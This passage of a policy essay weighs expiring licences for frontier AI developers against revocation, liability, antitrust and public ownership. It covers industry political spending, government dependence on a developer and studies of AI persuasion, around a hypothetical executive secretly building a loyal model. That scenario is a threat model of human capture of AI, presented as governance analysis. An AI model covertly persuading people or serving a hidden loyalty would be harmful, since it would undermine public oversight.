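The draft is good evidence that a regulated company will write rules that suit it, even one that has long campaigned for regulation. It is weaker evidence that licensing shuts out rivals, since cheap, self-certified audits would suit a newcomer too. Hashim thinks Anthropic was mainly protecting itself from a capricious government. After the June order, a company would understandably want any shutdown to need a judge's approval. But Anthropic went further than that problem required by having the judge weigh only one side's harms, which isn't necessary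 for the judge to be independent.

An expiry date would help limit the developers' power, because they would need a legislative majority every two years to renew a weak law. But each renewal would also give them another chance to rewrite the rules.

### Money, dependence and persuasion

A developer that needs a vote every two years to keep its licence will build relationships with the people who vote. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation. Idle chips would cost Calder $86 million in the first month of a lapse, so a developer of its size could fund a national campaign for about what it would lose by missing one renewal by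 a month.

The industry's money seems to have bought little in November's midterm elections. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, though AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters care about those subjects but will probably pay less attention to a clause about internal deployment, and donors usually get more of what they want when voters aren't paying attention. A regulated company can also back the winning side, as Anthropic did when it donated to the pro-safety camp, some of whose members may soon vote on laws that govern Anthropic.

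Federal contractors may not give money to federal candidates or parties, and Congress could extend that ban to licence holders. But it could do little to stop licence holders from funding independent campaigns, which the Supreme Court protects as speech, or to stop their executives from spending their own money on politics.

Government dependence on a developer may be harder to deal with than the developer's donations. After calling Claude a security risk, the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove it. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Anthropic's Mythos, although Trump had told every agency to stop using the company's products. If officials make exceptions for a company they have publicly denounced, they will find it very hard to deny renewal to one they like. Forethought recommends buying critical AI from several independent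 suppliers. A licensing law could also require each agency to rehearse switching suppliers and to tell Congress before the renewal vote how long the switch took.

A developer could also use AI to win support. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Covert persuasion looks weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot that covertly argued for a policy over eight weeks moved opinion by about one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

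The more realistic danger is therefore that a developer campaigns openly with better arguments than anyone else can produce. Limiting its staff to the models that customers can use would help, because its opponents could then use the same models, though they would still have less money to run them.

### Who has to stop an abusive insider?

Every check on a frontier developer can fail through capture or fear, but checks differ in who has to overcome the resistance. Suppose Calder's chief executive is secretly building a loyal model and has friends in government.

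| Check | Who must act? | Against what resistance? | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence | Nobody, until the date; then inspectors must enforce the lapse | Lobbying for renewal; a president who won't enforce | Permission ends |
| Permanent licence with revocation | A regulator with proof of a breach | Calder's lawyers and political friends | Calder continues |
| Liability | Someone the plot has harmed | Secrecy, cost and delay | Calder continues |
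| Antitrust | Competition authorities and courts | Years of litigation | Calder continues |
| Public ownership | The legislature or other officials | The head of government, who may be the plotter | The project continues |

Revocation is the closest alternative to expiry. It treats an honest company better because officials have to prove a fault, but that requirement also protects a plotter. Calder could keep training while it appealed, and the regulator might never open a case if its boss admired Calder's chief executive. An expiring licence also needs to be revocable, so that officials who discover a plot in the first month don't have to wait for the term to end.

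Liability works best against ordinary carelessness, because insurers and shareholders worry about paying for it. Nobody can sue over a hidden loyalty until it has done some harm, and a successful plotter would control the courts. Antitrust cases are slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a judge did not order remedies until September 2025. They also concern competition between companies, not the chief executive's control within one. But they could keep several developers closely matched, which would make it easier for the public to bear a refusal to renew one developer's licence.

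Public ownership would remove the shareholders, but the insiders would remain as officials. Forethought warns against putting all frontier development in a single project unless other risks make it necessary. The army was already a public body in 1689 and Parliament still thought it needed an expiry date, so a nationalised Calder would need one too.

The most awkward case in the table is a president who won't enforce a lapse. The TikTok ban shows that this can happen even when Congress has set a date and the Supreme Court has upheld the law. The ban took effect in January 2025, two days after the ruling. On 20 January, his first day in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. He repeated the delay several times, and the app kept running for about a year until its owner completed a deal.

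The law had some effect because it threatened TikTok's suppliers with enormous fines. Apple and Google kept the app out of their American stores for almost a month, until the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be fined. A licensing law could use the same pressure by making cloud companies liable for renting training capacity to an unlicensed developer and barring officials from waiving that liability.

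It could also let state attorneys general ask a court to stop unlicensed training, so that enforcement would not depend on one president. Rival developers have the expertise to notice a secret training run, but they would also have a reason to invent one, so it would be safer to let them bring evidence to a state than to let them sue.
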